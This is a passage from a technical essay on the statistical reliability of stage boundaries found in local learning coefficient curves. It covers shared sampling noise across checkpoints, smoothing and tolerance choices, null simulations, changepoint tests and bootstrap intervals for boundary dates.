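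The rise in LR5 is therefore indistinguishable from no change. There is still good evidence that the curve stopped falling around step 320,000, but the exact step is uncertain. If the curve is flat after that, its slope stays near zero, and noise mostly determines where the slope crosses zero.

The smallest change between two boundaries in the language model is the fall of 1.57 in LM3. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, it would need to be below 1.57/(2√2), or about 0.56, for the fall to exceed two standard deviations of their difference.

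Using more than two checkpoints relaxes this requirement. Hoogland and colleagues saved the model every 10 steps and did most of their analysis on checkpoints 100 steps apart, which gives 21 checkpoints from step 6,500 to step 8,500. If we fit a straight line to n equally spaced estimates with independent errors, the fitted change from one end to the other has a standard deviation of

σ · √( 12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)) )

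For 21 checkpoints this is 0.72σ, so the permitted error rises to about 1.1. With all 201 saved checkpoints it would be about 3.2.

These figures assume that the two dates were chosen in advance. The boundary rule instead selects a peak and a trough from the same data, and noise alone creates many of both. Among 20 independent estimates of a flat curve, the highest exceeds the lowest by 3.7σ on average. With σ = 0.56, that gap is 2.1, more than the whole fall in LM3. Smoothing narrows the gap, but the change measured between a chosen peak and trough will still tend to be too large.

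### Reusing the same noise at every checkpoint

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each estimate, so the chains at every checkpoint receive the same sequence of injected noise and the same batches of data. An unusually large kick at sampling step 50 then raises the estimate at one checkpoint and at its neighbors too, and much of the error cancels when we compare them. If the errors at two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the difference has a standard deviation of

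σ · √( 2(1 − ρ) )

The table applies this to the fall of 1.57.

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Largest σ at which 1.57 is two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (worst case) | 2σ | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1.41σ | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | 1.8 |

Ji and colleagues compared separate estimates for individual heads with a joint estimate for the group. Both sets of chains shared seeds, so their errors could be correlated. They therefore added the standard errors directly, which gives an upper bound on the standard error of the difference whatever the correlation.

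A correlation of 0.9 is plausible for nearby checkpoints. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* proves, under some conditions on the gradients, that two chains with the same starting point and the same noise probably stay close together when the data distribution changes in a way that barely affects the gradient. The theorem doesn't cover two checkpoints, whose chains start from different weights, but the reasoning is similar. For a single quadratic direction, with small steps and long chains, the correlation works out as

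2√r / (1 + r)

where r is the ratio of nβμ + γ at one checkpoint to its value at the other. The correlation is still 0.9 when r is 2.5. In a real network the curved directions also rotate as the weights change, so checkpoints 2,000 steps apart could have a much lower correlation than neighbors do.

When noise is reused across checkpoints, a smooth curve no longer indicates a precise estimate. Independent errors make a curve visibly jagged, but shared errors change gradually from one checkpoint to the next and can look like development. Suppose the contribution of one group of directions rises by 10 while that of another falls by 10, so the true curve is flat. If the reused noise exaggerates the first group by 5% and understates the second by 5%, the estimate gains 10.5 and loses 9.5. The estimated curve then drifts smoothly upward by 1, and adding more checkpoints doesn't remove this error.

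Hoogland and colleagues compared a curve made with reused seeds to one made with varying seeds. The two had the same overall shape, and the difference was barely noticeable except late in training, so reused noise is unlikely to have produced the large rises. The comparison is weaker evidence about LM3, because its change of 1.57 is under 3% of the curve's total rise and would be hard to judge by eye on a plot of the whole run.

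Reusing the same noise at each checkpoint might also partly explain why the curves for individual heads look so clean. Wang and colleagues found clear turning points in their refined LLC curves but not in the Hessian traces of the same heads. The trace for head 1:6 has two peaks, and they could not tell whether the second was a real turning point, the end of a plateau or an artifact of an unstable estimate. They followed Hoogland and colleagues' sampling procedure, so they presumably reused the noise for the LLC. If they drew new random vectors for the trace at each checkpoint, the two curves would differ in visible noise even if they were equally accurate.

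The proper check is to repeat the whole curve several times, with shared noise within each curve and new noise between curves. A researcher can then measure the fall from step 6,500 to step 8,500 in each curve and see how much it varies, without having to know ρ. If the average fall across ten curves were 1.57, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the average would be about 0.25, and noise would be a poor explanation for the fall. Hitchcock and Hoogland needed about 15 minutes on a TPU for each head's curve, so ten repeats for a single head would take about two and a half hours. They also found fewer spikes in the loss traces with RMSProp than with plain SGLD. Spikes matter when seeds are reused, because the same chain might spike at several neighboring checkpoints and put a bump in the curve.

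### From a noisy curve to a list of boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues name four choices that affect the result: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to measure the slope against t or log t, and the tolerance. Fixing all four makes the boundaries reproducible because the procedure needs no further judgment, but other equally sensible choices may give different boundaries.

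Checkpoint spacing limits what the curve can show. The curve can only show a peak near step 6,500 and a trough near step 8,500 if there are checkpoints near both, so a series that doubles the step number each time would miss LM3. If checkpoints are very close together, however, the slope between neighbors is mostly noise. At step 17,000, checkpoints 100 steps apart are only 0.006 apart in log t. If each estimate has an independent error of 0.5, the error in the slope between them is about 120, roughly ten times the average slope in LM4. At step 900, the same spacing and error give a slope error of only 6.7. Late boundaries are therefore harder to locate even if the estimates are equally precise throughout.

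Some smoothing is therefore unavoidable, and it can merge boundaries. Suppose the true curve peaks at step 6,500, reaches a trough at step 8,500 and follows a cubic near them. The two points are 0.268 apart in log t. A Gaussian process is not exactly a moving average, but a moving average weighted by a bell curve shows the effect well enough. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of h in log t, the distance between the smoothed peak and trough is

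2 · √( 0.134² − h² )

With h = 0.1, the peak and trough move to about steps 6,800 and 8,130, and the fall between them shrinks from 1.57 to 0.46. Once h exceeds 0.134, both disappear, and the smoothed curve rises throughout, with its flattest point near step 7,430. If the slope there is within the tolerance, stages LM2 and LM4 meet at a single boundary. Otherwise, they merge into one long stage.

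The effect of smoothing also depends on whether the window has a fixed width in t or in log t. A window of 500 steps covers more than half of the training up to step 900, but only 3% of the training up to step 17,000. It could blur an early boundary badly while removing little of the late noise.

Measuring the slope against t instead of log t can add or remove a shoulder. Suppose the estimated LLC rises by 0.0030 per step at step 1,000, by 0.0022 at step 1,500 and by 0.0025 at step 2,000. Against t, the slope has a minimum near step 1,500, and the rule puts a boundary there if the tolerance allows. Against log t, the slopes are 3.0, 3.3 and 5.0, so there is no minimum and no boundary.

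The tolerance matters most where the curve is shallow. In LM5 the estimated LLC rises by 1.77, an average slope of about 1.6 per unit of log t. A tolerance of 2 would accept most of the small dips in slope there, including those caused by noise. It could also reject a real pause in the middle of a steep rise.

### Do different training runs give the same boundaries?

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five seeds, varying the initial weights and batch order. The regression model went through all five stages every time. In the language model, only the first four stages were consistent, and LM5 split further in three of the five runs. They also saw a possible split in the main run, but the late estimates were too noisy to draw any conclusion.

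Finding the same sequence in five separate runs is the best available evidence that sampling noise did not create the early boundaries, because unrelated noise would be unlikely to repeat it. It can't rule out a systematic bias from γ, nβ or the step size, which would recur in every run. Five runs is also a small sample, since a stage that appears in only 55% of runs would still appear in all five about one time in twenty.

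Noise might also explain why LM3 was missing from some of Wang and colleagues' extra runs. They used 4 chains for each estimate, while Hoogland and colleagues used 20 for their main curve. If the chains are independent, the error would be about 2.2 times as large with 4 chains, which could hide a fall as small as 1.57. But some of those networks might really have developed without such a fall. Re-estimating the curves for those runs with more chains would distinguish the two explanations.

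For a comparison with ablation, the timing of the boundaries matters more than their number. Five runs can all have an LM3 stage, but with boundaries that differ by thousands of steps from run to run. Averaging their curves would then flatten the peak and trough that define the stage.

### Counting false boundaries

A null test measures how often the rule finds boundaries in a curve that has none.

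1. Draw a smooth curve with the same overall rise as the real one, but with no peaks, troughs or shoulders.
2. Estimate the real LLC curve many times with new seeds, and subtract the average from each repeat. What remains is a set of realistic error curves.
3. Add a whole error curve to the smooth one. Keeping it whole preserves the correlation between checkpoints and the extra noise late in training.
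4. Apply the same smoothing, slope measure and tolerance as for the real data.
5. Repeat this many times, and count the boundaries and where they fall.

A rough calculation shows why the answer could be very different in different stages. Suppose the smoothed curve has a true slope m, the noise in its slope has a standard deviation s, and that noise stays correlated over a distance ℓ in log t. For Gaussian noise with a bell-shaped correlation, a standard result called Rice's formula gives the expected number of times the slope crosses zero over a length L:

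( L / πℓ ) · exp( −m² / 2s² )

For the stretch from step 900 to step 50,000, L is about 4.0. With m = 5, s = 2.5 and ℓ = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.7 false boundaries per curve, not counting false shoulders. Halving the noise to s = 1.25 reduces this to about 0.004. But in a stage as shallow as LM5, which has a slope of 1.6, the lower noise level still produces about 1.5 false boundaries. These noise levels are invented, so the calculation can't show that the extra stages in LM5 are false, only that noise could split LM5 in several runs while leaving the steeper stages intact.

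The same simulation can measure how often the rule misses a real boundary. A researcher would add a drop of 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500 to the smooth curve, then count how many noisy versions of that curve still have an LM3. If only 60% did, it would be unsurprising for a few training runs to lack one.

Change-point methods are another statistical tool for this problem. They test whether a series is better described by one trend or by different trends before and after some point, and they control how often a series with no change triggers a false detection. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints (2020)* does this for streams of data. It detects when the task a network is learning has changed by comparing the prediction scores of saved models, using a likelihood-ratio test with a bound on false detections.

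No published study appears to have applied such a method to an LLC curve. The simplest version would fit connected straight lines to the estimates against log t, much as Aoyama and colleagues did for prefix matching. The researcher would add a bend only if it improved the fit by more than bends do in the null simulations. A plateau would then be a segment with a start, an end and a slope near zero, so the researcher would not need to pick one checkpoint from the middle of it. The method would have to allow for correlated errors, because the usual formulas assume independent ones, and using them would add too many bends to the fit of a curve made with reused noise.

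### Giving each boundary an interval

Hoogland and colleagues report each boundary as a single training step, but the data support a range of steps, which can be estimated by resampling the chains. The language model has 20 chains at each checkpoint. If each chain receives the same noise at every checkpoint, its values form a complete curve across training. A researcher can draw 20 of these curves at random, allowing repeats, then average them and apply the boundary rule. After repeating this a thousand times, the researcher can take the middle 95% of the steps found for a boundary as its interval. This takes little compute, since it needs no new sampling if the results for each chain were saved.

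Some draws will have extra boundaries and others will lack one, so the researcher should also report how often each boundary appears. An interval of 6,300 to 6,700 means little if the boundary exists in only half the draws. The method also works poorly with very few chains, since four chains allow only 35 different selections. It can't capture errors that all the chains share, such as an error in the baseline loss, so the researcher still needs at least a few complete repeats with new seeds.

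The interval is narrower when the curve turns more sharply, because near a peak the error in the date is roughly the error in the slope divided by the slope's rate of change. With a slope error of 2.5, a sharp peak at step 6,500 whose slope changes by 130 per unit of log t can be dated to within about 2%, or 125 steps. A broad peak at the same step whose slope changes by only 10 has an uncertainty of about 25%. It could lie anywhere from roughly step 5,100 to step 8,300, a range that would include the onset of many unrelated mechanisms.

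The onset measured by ablation also needs an interval, which may be the wider of the two. Ji and colleagues ranked components on artificial prompts and on natural text at 12 checkpoints. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.89 for their sampling-based measure but only 0.35 for the effects of zero ablation. This difference comes from the choice of text, not random noise, so a researcher would have to measure the onset on several kinds of text, and on repeated samples of each, before deciding whether it agrees with a boundary.
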